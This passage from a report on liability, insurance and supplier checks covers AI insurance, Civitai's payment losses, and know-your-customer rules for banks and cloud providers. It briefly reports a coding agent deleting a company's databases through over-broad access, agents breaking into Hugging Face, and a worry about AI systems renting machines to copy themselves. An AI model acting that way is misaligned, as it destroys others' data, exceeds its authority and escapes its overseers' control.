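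By 31 July 2026, insurers had made 4,078 state-level filings of such exclusions, and 2,369 were in force. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, took these figures from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance. An insurer can file an exclusion and never use it, so the figures don't measure how many customers have one in their policy. AIG, for example, asked for permission to exclude AI but told a regulator it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. WR Berkley proposed a much broader clause that would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

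An insurance policy that excludes AI can give a cloud provider more reason to check its customers. If a court holds the provider liable for patients injured by a model it hosts, the provider must pay them itself. A company as rich as Microsoft would then gain more from preventing the accident than if an insurer were paying. The exclusion doesn't give a small developer more reason to prevent a large accident, because the developer would lose everything with or without it.

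### What AI policies cover

Munich Re insures companies against errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million. Chaucer and Armilla (2026) announced a joint product that offers each organisation at least $25 million of cover for losses caused by a model's behaviour without any cyber incident. Armilla tests models for vulnerabilities before covering them, and avoids medical diagnostics and mental health applications, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026).

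Many cyber insurers have confirmed that their policies cover security failures that AI causes. But Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. It also describes an accident that a cyber policy might not cover, because these policies are usually written for intrusions and there was no intruder. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the databases of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds, using a valid password-like token that gave it too much access.

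The specialist policies have gaps too. Hunton's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes that some cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. A frontier developer would struggle to show that it can explain its own models.

A $50 million limit also gives the insurer little reason to demand expensive safety work. The developer in the earlier example has $100 million in assets and could halve a 2% yearly risk of a $1 billion disaster for $4 million a year. An insurer covering the first $50 million would save an expected $500,000 a year from that work, and the developer would save $1 million. Even if they shared the cost, it would exceed their combined savings of $1.5 million. The insurer would have to cover $300 million, six times Munich Re's maximum, for their combined savings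 to match the cost.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI insure themselves

In the filing for its stock market listing in October 2026, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance had not fully paid for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement was 30 times the limit of Munich Re's policy.

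Much less is public about OpenAI's insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the company had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower.

The largest developers would apparently buy more insurance if they could. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that they were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". For now they mostly have to rely on their own money. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it could pay for a $1 billion accident without insurance and already has a financial reason to prevent one. Compulsory insurance would therefore matter most for small developers, and for disasters so large that even Anthropic couldn't pay.

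### What changed after the summer of 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, other developers disclosed similar incidents. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found in late August that insurers were still covering AI and were mostly clarifying how existing policy wording applied to it. Some were discussing narrower exclusions, such as for a single model that causes losses at many organisations, or for an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision.

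By October, Verisk was considering new optional exclusions for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to buy elsewhere. Marsh makes its money arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping policies broad. Cowbell announced a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents, on sale from January 2027. The policy covers agents that exceed their authority and may also cover injuries, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

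The law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) considers who could claim after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The victim's cyber policy would probably cover the attack, since a typical policy covers unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. The developer's cyber policy would not automatically cover what the developer owed the victim. Its professional liability policy might, but generally only if the victim alleged that the developer had done something wrong. So an insurer may well pay for a rogue agent's attack without ever having dealt with the company that built the agent.

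The incidents probably explain little of this. ISO had written its exclusions a year earlier, and insurers were already selling AI policies. The incidents also caused no reported damage, according to Reuters. Cyber insurers became much stricter only after ransomware cost them a lot of money, and AI insurers may likewise wait for large claims.

### AIUC-1, a certificate with insurance attached

The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has gone furthest in combining insurance with safety checks. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 requirements in six areas, including security, safety and reliability.

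A company that wants the certificate first works with AIUC to fix any gaps, according to the audit firm Schellman. AIUC then tests the agent for problems such as invented answers, data leaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. After that, a separate audit firm decides whether the company meets the standard. Sensiba, another audit firm, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs as well as documents. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

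A company that fails the first round can't get the certificate until it fixes the problems. It is less clear what happens when a certified agent fails a quarterly test. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, became the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Its agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). The policy covers mistakes such as an agent giving a customer wrong information. Lovable, a platform for AI-written software, got its certificate in August, with cover from the Lloyd's of London insurance market (Stan, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, 2026).

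AIUC has a conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, helps companies meet it, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also accredits the auditors, whom the companies choose and pay. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That is a reasonable answer if AIUC bears much of the loss, but its announcement says that "leading insurers" provide the cover, so other companies probably bear much of the risk.

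The standard is also weakest on the largest dangers. It requires companies to "implement or document" safeguards against catastrophic misuse, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, and Zeltser warns that paperwork alone can satisfy some of these requirements. Testing whether a voice agent leaks customer data doesn't establish whether its underlying model could help someone attack a hospital.

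No cloud provider appears to require AIUC-1 or a similar certificate from the developers it hosts, and no cloud provider's insurer is known to have asked for one. Demand for these certificates comes from businesses that buy AI agents and want reassurance about them. AIUC-1 wouldn't suit a cloud provider very well, because it covers a particular agent in a particular set-up, and the company seeking the certificate chooses the agent. A host worried about a new frontier model would need someone to test the model itself, preferably before its release.

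### Proposals to make insurers regulate AI

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed combining three changes. Developers of advanced AI would be strictly liable for the harm it causes. Courts could award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, even if the developer had not acted maliciously or recklessly. And developers would have to carry liability insurance.

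Weil's reason for using punitive damages is that nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts. He would charge developers for that risk when a smaller, related accident happens. Suppose a model has a one in 100,000 yearly chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, which makes the expected harm $100 million a year. It also has a 1% yearly chance of a $50 million accident with the same underlying cause. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer expects to pay an extra $100 million a year, the same as the catastrophic risk it creates. (The figures are invented.)

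This improves safety only if the precautions that prevent the smaller accident also make the catastrophe less likely. Otherwise, a developer could fix the minor fault and leave the dangerous one alone. The award in the example would be 200 times the victim's loss, but the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the loss would be constitutional. Some states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so Weil's second and third proposals would conflict there unless the law changed.

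Cristian Trout would rely more on insurers. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he proposed that frontier developers be strictly liable, up to a limit, for catastrophic AI accidents and near misses, and that they buy insurance to cover that liability. The liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue nobody else. A cloud provider would then owe nothing for these accidents and would have no legal reason to check the developer, so the insurer would have to do all the checking.

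*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests that the government insure risks that no private insurer could cover. Each developer would pay a fee based on how dangerous experts thought its models were, and some of the money could fund safety research. The fee would give developers a reason to reduce the risk before anything went wrong. Its size would depend heavily on the judgment of experts, who have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from.

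Private insurers have the same difficulty with smaller accidents. They can run thousands of simulated attacks to learn how often an agent leaks data when someone tricks it, but to set a fair premium they also need to know how often people will try to trick it and how much a leak will cost. According to Reuters, AI losses are hard to price partly because there have been so few claims.

Correlated losses are a bigger obstacle, since thousands of companies may rely on the same model. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. If a faulty model led 1,000 customers to claim $50 million each, insurers would owe $50 billion, more than three times the value of the global cyber insurance market last year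 (nearly $15 billion).

Insurers also care about the claims they pay, which can differ from the harm the public suffers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that insurance could strengthen a voluntary agreement AI companies had signed on safety controls. If a company's staff reported a safety problem internally, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to refuse to cover the executives' personal liability. Sacks meant this to encourage executives to fix problems, but they could also protect their cover by discouraging staff from reporting them.

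### How nuclear insurance handles very large accidents

Nuclear power is a US precedent for an industry that could not get full insurance against its worst accident. In the 1950s, insurers offered far less cover than a serious reactor accident might require, and prospective reactor suppliers did not want to risk unlimited liability. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get the industry started.

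The operator of a nuclear power plant must now buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the excess. Each can owe up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With 95 reactors, these contributions could reach roughly $15.8 billion, bringing the total available, including the site's own insurance, to $16.3 billion.

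If a nuclear accident caused $10 billion of damage, insurers would pay the first $500 million, and operators would pay the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million for each reactor, over a little more than four years. If the damage exceeded $16.3 billion, operators would owe nothing for the excess, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. The US system has never come close to this limit. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million.

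Sharing the cost of an accident gives every nuclear operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up an organisation that inspects its members' plants. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the first layer of insurance, also inspects them. But the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every plant and can shut it down, so insurance does not deserve all the credit for the industry's safety record.

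A similar fund for AI would have far fewer members. If five frontier developers had to provide the same $15.8 billion, each would owe almost $3.2 billion. Anthropic could pay that from its cash, but a small developer could not. Each developer would bear a fifth of any large loss, compared with about 1% for the owner of a single reactor, so it would have a much stronger reason to watch the others. Developers might still refuse to let rivals examine their unreleased models, whereas nuclear operators have fewer trade secrets to protect from each other.

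The Act also protects suppliers. The operator's insurance covers anyone who may be liable for an accident, including the company that built the reactor. If Congress copied this for AI, the fund would pay claims against cloud providers too, and they would have little reason to check their customers.

Congress could instead require cloud providers to ask for proof of insurance before renting a developer enough chips to train a frontier model. Nuclear plants need insurance to get a licence, but AI developers need no such licence, so the check would happen when they rent chips. Checking that a policy exists is simpler than judging a safety test, and providers could do it without the expertise to judge one. The rule would have to apply to every large provider, or developers could move to one that didn't ask. Developers with their own data centres would need a separate rule. Requiring insurance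 would improve safety only if insurers checked the models properly, and they would need competent auditors to do that.

### Who would do the audits

Two California bills from 2025 proposed different ways of organising AI auditors. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The 2025 version of AB 1405 required auditors to register with the state and gave the public a way to report misconduct by them.

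The early version of SB 813 would have made a certificate valuable to developers even if no insurer asked for one. But if several organisations could issue certificates, developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient, much as insurance buyers once looked for the cyber insurer that asked the fewest questions. The attorney general would have had to notice which organisations were too lenient and revoke their authority to certify. Only registering auditors, as in AB 1405, would make bad ones easier to trace but wouldn't establish what a good audit includes.

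An insurer has more reason than a developer to want a strict auditor, because it loses money if the auditor misses something. The insurer could choose and pay the auditor, so the developer couldn't pick a lenient one. A cloud provider could rely on the same report and save the cost of its own audit. In the earlier example, an audit costs $1 million a year, while an insurer with a $50 million limit would save at most $500,000 a year from safer behaviour. The insurer wouldn't pay for the audit unless the law required it or the provider shared the cost.

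## An AI image site and its suppliers

As far as outsiders can tell, no insurer or cloud provider has yet forced a frontier developer to change its safety practices. But suppliers have forced changes at Civitai, a smaller AI business. Its website lets people share models that generate images, and it sells credits, called Buzz, for running them there. Civitai's computing supplier left in December 2023 and its card processor in May 2025, and the company tightened its rules around the time of each departure.

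### Why the computing supplier left

In 2023 a start-up called OctoML generated images for the AI image site Civitai from descriptions that users typed, running the models on servers it rented from AWS. On 5 December the news site 404 Media published an investigation based on leaked Slack messages from OctoML. Executives had thought some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography", but OctoML had decided to keep Civitai as a customer. Users were also making sexual images of real people without their consent.

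OctoML at first indicated that it would keep Civitai as a customer and add safeguards, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. It introduced a filter so broad that the prompt "woman nude" was blocked, but within days it ended the relationship, citing its commitment to "the safe and responsible use of AI".

OctoML's executives must already have known most of what the article reported about the images. The article made this information public, including to any prosecutor or claimant who might want to use the Slack messages as proof that the executives knew. OctoML's fear of scandal is therefore hard to separate from its fear of the law, but knowledge alone had not been enough to make it act.

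Civitai changed its own rules on the day of the investigation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. It blocked prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. It also added a compulsory modification that steered the image model away from depicting children when a prompt had a mature theme. By that evening, Civitai had applied this modification to more than 1.4 million images. Two days later, reporters could still generate sexual images of some celebrities.

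OctoML's departure probably hurt Civitai less than the publicity did. By Saturday morning, Civitai was telling users that it had found a possible replacement and that adult images could be back the next day. Kraakman's third condition for gatekeeper liability, that the wrongdoer can't simply turn to another supplier, did not hold.

OctoML, which handled the prompts and images, eventually acted. There is no public sign that AWS, which rented machines to OctoML, intervened. AWS may not have known what OctoML's customers were generating.

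### Why the card processor left

Payment companies had also tolerated Civitai for some time. Stripe's rules prohibited adult content, but in September 2023 404 Media reported that Stripe was processing payments for Civitai and another site where people made AI pornography. 404 Media later found that Stripe was still serving both sites after cutting off WishTender, a gift-list service that sex workers used. Stripe was also slow to act on OpenDream, an AI image generator. Bellingcat's *OpenDream Claims to be an AI Art Platform* (2024) found that OpenDream had sold plans allowing sexual prompts since at least December 2023, but its Stripe checkout did not stop working until July 2024. Stripe would not comment on OpenDream's account.

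Civitai moved to a different payment processor, Paddle, in August 2024. Civitai (2025) later told its users that payment companies had given it an ultimatum in January 2025: "Remove NSFW entirely or lose the ability to process payments." (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexual material here.) According to Civitai, better moderation would not have satisfied the payment companies.

Civitai tried a compromise that spring. It banned depictions of incest, self-harm, bodily excretions, hypnosis and guns pointed at people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped creators from earning money on content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find. The compromise failed, and on 20 May Civitai announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that its processor would leave that Friday, though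 the processor left a day earlier than planned.

Civitai said that some payment companies class generative AI sites as high-risk, especially those that allow adult material, "even when it's legal and moderated". It did not name the processor, so this account is one-sided, and Civitai had every reason to call its moderation adequate. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* instead attributes the processor's departure to Civitai's problem with non-consensual images. Both explanations could be true, since a processor worried about illegal images may find it simplest to refuse all sexual ones.

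The most useful safety change came after the processor had left. On 23 May Civitai banned models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that this would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual pornography, at least for a while. The ban can't be credited to the processor alone, because Civitai attributed it to new laws in the US and Europe as well as to payment companies. Earlier that week President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

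### Where the customers and the models went

Losing card payments hurt Civitai far more than losing OctoML had. It tried gift cards and cryptocurrency, but the number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. In October it turned a safe-for-work version of the site into a separate platform that took cards through Stripe, and stopped users from spending free credits on adult images.

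In April 2026 Civitai made the safe-for-work version its main site and moved adult material to another address, civitai.red, largely because of payment processors, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Sogni's *Civitai alternative*, a competitor's page, says the adult site takes only cryptocurrency. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) shows that both sites were still adding features in November. The payment companies were no longer involved with the pornography, but Civitai still offered it.

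Users also got around the ban on models of real people by reuploading more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Some other sites followed Civitai. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure. These restrictions made it harder to find a convenient host, which is about as much as a supplier can achieve when other suppliers will still take the customer.

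Civitai itself did not fully enforce the May 2025 ban. Biometric Update reported in February 2026 that requests for deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) were still available on the site. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analysed 14 months of public "bounties" from before the ban, in which users offered payment for content. Most requests were for small add-on files that steer an image model towards a particular subject, and 86% of the deepfake requests involved such files.

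Hugging Face had rules against non-consensual sexual images too. The non-profit AI Forensics asked the nine most popular image-editing tools there as of June 2026 to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did. It also put up a decoy tool that produced no images. In a week the decoy received 1,081 submissions, of which 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual ones targeted a minor (Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*). Only 3% of the tools it audited checked their output. A host could have run the same decoy test to find out what people used these tools for.

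### How card companies pass the pressure down

A bank, often working through a processor such as Stripe, signs up websites to accept Visa and Mastercard and promises the card networks that these merchants will follow their rules. If a merchant breaks the rules, the network can fine the bank. The bank's contract generally lets it recover the fine from the processor, which can try to recover it from the merchant. Like an indemnity, this arrangement protects the bank and the processor only if the merchant can pay, so they have a reason to drop a risky merchant early.

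A card network can also require specific checks. Since October 2021, Mastercard has required banks to certify that adult sites verify the age and identity of the people depicted, review material before publishing it and deal with complaints. An AI image site would struggle to meet the age and identity requirement because most of the people in its images are not real.

Part of the pressure on the card networks comes from their dealings with Pornhub. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing its payments in December 2020 after a newspaper investigation into videos of child abuse, and within days Pornhub took down the videos unverified users had uploaded. The next year Serena Fleites sued Visa and Pornhub's owner, MindGeek (now called Aylo). She said that a boyfriend had posted a sexual video of her as a child, that MindGeek took weeks to remove it, and that Visa had helped the company profit from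 such videos.

In 2022 the federal court in Los Angeles refused to dismiss Visa from *Fleites v. MindGeek*. Within about a week, Visa cut ties with MindGeek's advertising business, The Washington Times (2022) reported. Visa had kept serving that business after the 2020 scandal, so the ruling very likely influenced Visa's decision, though the ruling also brought bad publicity.

In September 2025 Judge Wesley Hsu dismissed all the claims against Visa. According to Buchalter's interpretation in *Fleites v. MindGeek S.A.R.L. & Visa Inc* (2025), he did so because passive commercial conduct did not make a payment company part of a trafficking conspiracy. After the plaintiffs strengthened their allegations, Hsu let the claims under the federal trafficking statute and California's unfair competition law go ahead on 9 July 2026, but permanently dismissed a separate civil conspiracy claim, according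 to Payments Dive. He found that the plaintiffs now alleged more than a routine commercial relationship (Daily Journal's *Visa must face trafficking conspiracy claims over Pornhub payments* (2026)), but no court has found Visa liable.

A hedge fund that had financed and advised Pornhub's parent company was dismissed from the case the same month. *Claims Tossed That Fund Backed Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs had not shown that the fund was directly connected to the traffickers or knew the site was "rampant" with abuse. The fund would have been easier to sue if it had investigated the videos before lending.

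Pornhub's owners can pay at least some of their own liabilities. Clough (2026), in *Pornhub Gets Initial Nod For $120M Child Content Class Deal*, reports that in November a judge gave preliminary approval to a $120 million settlement of class claims against them. The case for making a supplier pay is weaker when the wrongdoer can pay damages itself.

Claimants have also started suing suppliers in AI cases. In early 2026 three women sued an Arizona network of businesses that allegedly turned their social media photographs into pornography and taught subscribers to do the same. KGUN 9's *Lawsuit* reports that they also sued an AI infrastructure provider, for supplying models without protections, and a payment processor. The women say the processor knowingly took the business after many mainstream processors had refused it. If courts accept that argument, each refusal would make the customer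 riskier for the next supplier, so refused customers would find it harder to move elsewhere.

### Suppliers that kept serving deepfake sites

Other technology companies kept supplying sites dedicated to sexual images of people who had not consented. Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale examined 400 web addresses in February and March 2026. They found 88 sites hosting AI-generated images of this kind, including 38 dedicated to them, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). They identified Cloudflare most often as the hosting provider, Google as the supplier of security certificates and advertising, and Proton Mail as the email provider.

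Some of these companies had more opportunity to notice than others. Cloudflare often relays a site's traffic without storing its files, and software issues security certificates automatically. An advertising company is better placed to notice, since it places adverts next to the content and shares in the revenue. Anyone with a browser could see what the 38 sites offered, but a supplier with millions of customers who sign up online may never look at one of them until somebody complains.

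Prosecutors can act against a site without waiting for its suppliers to investigate it. On 14 September 2026, Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, announced that his office had seized 12 websites with sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people (gen-ai.news' *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026)).

### Lawful games on Steam and itch.io

While these sites stayed up, payment companies' rules led online shops to remove or hide lawful video games. In July 2025 an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, urged payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games depicting rape and incest. Steam, the largest shop for PC games, removed many sexual titles and banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. The smaller shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including many unrelated to the complaint.

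Each company attributed the decision to someone else. Itch.io said that it had to act quickly to keep its ability to take payments. Mastercard said that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on the shops, and that it allowed lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had not spoken to it directly, but that Valve's payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage the brand. These statements can all be true, because a network can write a vague rule and leave the banks and processors to guess what it covers. They will guess cautiously if they would have to pay the fine.

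Hamdani's model predicts this over-enforcement, since a processor loses very little when a lawful game disappears. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* contrasts the games with the Civitai models that people had used to make non-consensual images, though the same commercial pressure removed both.

A game's developer could complain to the shop, but had no contract with the bank or card network, so it had no obvious way to challenge their rules. The shop could argue with its processor but risked being dropped. Itch.io later restored free adult games, which need no payment processing. Similarly, Civitai's users can appeal to it against bans and removals, but Civitai had no comparable way to appeal against its processor's decision and spent months asking other processors to take it on. Sex workers had faced the same obstacle earlier, and the American Civil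 Liberties Union took their complaint about Mastercard to the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator (404 Media).

### When dropping a customer is cheap

The payment companies' behaviour makes more sense given how little they earn from each site. Suppose, using invented figures, that an image site sells $6 million of credits a year and its processor keeps 1%, or $60,000, after paying the bank and the card network. A 5% yearly chance of a $2 million penalty has an expected cost of $100,000, so the processor should drop the site. Hiring someone to check the images might remove the risk, but at $80,000 a year it would cost more than the processor earns from the account. A computing supplier that faced the same risk but made $900,000 a year from the site would gain by paying for the checks. OctoML did try a filter before it stopped supplying the site, though that is only one case.

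A large frontier developer is worth far more to its cloud provider than Civitai was to any of its suppliers, so the provider has a stronger reason to pay for checks and a much weaker reason to drop the developer as a customer. The provider also has less evidence to act on. OctoML's staff could look at an image and suspect a crime, and a reporter could test the filter by typing two words. Inadequate testing of a new model usually isn't illegal, and it leaves no such visible evidence until someone uses the model to do harm. A journalist with leaked messages might still expose it, as happened to OctoML, but the cloud provider would then have to decide whether the developer's tests were inadequate. No payment company had to make such a difficult judgment about Civitai, because each could protect itself by refusing all adult content.

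## Customer checks required of banks and cloud providers

The payment companies that dropped Civitai had no agreed standard for checking an AI image site, so they refused whatever looked risky. Banks have a far more detailed standard for money laundering. The law sets out how they must check their customers, and a regulator can punish a bank for skipping the checks without showing that anyone was harmed. Researchers and legislators have proposed a similar duty for cloud providers. In November 2026, the US government introduced part of such a duty through its AI chip export rules.

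### How a bank checks its customers

The original know-your-customer check is the one US banks must carry out under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and several later laws. Before opening an account, a bank must identify the customer, which for a person means collecting a name, address, date of birth and identification number. For most companies, it must also find out who owns or controls them.

The bank then has to monitor the account. It notes what sort of payments to expect, and its software raises an alert when payments don't fit, such as when a flower shop starts depositing $200,000 in cash every week. An employee investigates the alert. If the payments still look suspicious and involve at least $5,000, the bank generally has 30 days to send a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, and must not tell the customer about the report.

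A duty to check customers removes the main incentive to stay ignorant, because a bank that never checks has already broken the law. Checking is also safer than under ordinary liability rules, because customers can't sue a bank for reporting them and claimants can't obtain the report in a lawsuit, although they can often obtain the underlying business records.

### Why more reports can mean less information

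The economist Előd Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled what happens when the government fines banks for failing to report money laundering. A bank can rarely be sure that a payment is criminal. Suppose that a report costs it $100 to prepare and that the fine for missing a laundered payment is $10,000. The bank will report any payment with more than a 1% chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $1 million, it will report anything above one in 10,000, which might include a good part of its ordinary business. (The figures are invented.)

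Investigators then can't tell which reports the bank took seriously. If a bank reported every payment, its reports wouldn't help them at all. Takáts pointed out that US fines and reports had both risen while money laundering prosecutions had fallen. He suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, to give them a reason to leave out the weak ones.

A later survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, found that 19 of them reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. The institute wants banks to have lighter duties, and investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, so the 4% probably understates how useful the reports are. Even so, the banks reviewed a lot of alerts for a modest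 number of leads.

There is better evidence that customer checks change where money goes. *Drug Money and Bank Lending* (Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, 2020) found that after Colombia tightened its rules in 2008, bank deposits fell in towns with a lot of drug trafficking. The banks that lost those deposits lent less in other towns, where small firms with no connection to drugs cut investment and jobs. The study doesn't establish what happened to the drug money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seize well under 1% of laundered criminal proceeds, though that figure doesn't count any crime the checks deterred.

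### Lawful customers who lost their accounts

A bank can also over-enforce by closing accounts to reduce its risk. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border in 2018 and estimated that about 80% had recently closed accounts for reasons related to money laundering risk. Some of those customers were presumably criminals, but the area also has many legitimate small businesses that deal in cash, and a bank may earn less from such an account than it costs to monitor.

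Charities have had similar trouble. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of US charities working abroad reported difficulties with banks. Delayed transfers were much more common than closed accounts, but a delay can be serious for a charity trying to buy food in a war zone.

### The TD Bank penalty

While other banks were reporting defensively, TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the Justice Department. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and one of them bribed employees with gift cards. In October 2024 the bank's US business pleaded guilty to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act and conspiring to launder money, and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

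The bank had kept its compliance budget roughly flat while its business grew. Its auditors and regulators had repeatedly criticised its monitoring over the previous decade, so the people responsible for fixing the problem knew about it. A large penalty that comes after six years of neglect may seem too distant to justify spending more now, as it probably did to Cox when it kept its pirating subscribers.

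Still, prosecutors had a much easier case against TD than a victim would have had, because they could measure how much the bank had failed to monitor without proving that better monitoring would have stopped a particular crime. A regulator also limited the size of TD's US retail banking business, which may worry a growing bank more than a fine does.

### From bank accounts to computing

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed adapting these duties to cloud computing. At the time, no US law required cloud providers to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced AI chips. Under the proposed scheme, the government would set a threshold for the total computing a customer uses. Providers would check customers above it, keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched the government's high-risk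 profiles. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, and the government could order providers to refuse service. Officials would need to review the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing.

A high threshold would avoid much of the trouble that Takáts described. Banks handle millions of payments that might be criminal, but very few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Even if every provider defensively reported every training run above the threshold, officials could probably read all the reports.

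Egan and Heim were concerned about both national security and safety. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best American chips could still rent them in the cloud. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals, partly because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. For safety, they wanted the government to have early warning of sudden advances and a way to enforce later rules through cloud providers. They also wanted providers to confirm that each customer was a genuine legal entity, in case an AI system tried to rent machines to copy itself.

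The following year, Heim and colleagues worked out in more detail how cloud providers could act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Verifying would include checking that customers' activities matched what they had told the government.

Providers already do much of the security work and record keeping for business reasons. Heim and colleagues thought a careful provider and a careful customer could together keep out most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not hackers working for a government. Better records would also help in ordinary liability cases, since investigators could use them to trace an accident to the developer responsible.

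Enforcement could begin with a simple document check. Before renting out enough chips for a very large training run, the provider would ask for proof that the developer had notified the government. If a job looked suspicious, the provider could slow or pause it during an investigation, which is less drastic than closing the account. Heim and colleagues also wanted developers to have a right of appeal.

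### What a provider can measure

A cloud provider already has a customer's billing address, payment details and internet addresses, but customers can fake much of this. For the few customers that rent enough chips to train a frontier model, a provider could also commission a report on the company's owners, as banks do for high-risk clients.

The amount of computing is harder to fake, because providers bill for it. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. A hundred days is about 8.6 million seconds, so the customer can perform at most 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the real figure might be 40% of that, or roughly 3.5 × 10²⁵. The provider can improve the estimate by measuring power consumption or reading the chips' built-in counters.

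A developer could get around a threshold of 10²⁶ operations by training one model in three stages, each at a different provider, so that each provider would record only about a third of the total. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers track computing speed as well, since each provider in this example would see 10,000 chips working at once. Providers would also need to share some information with one another.

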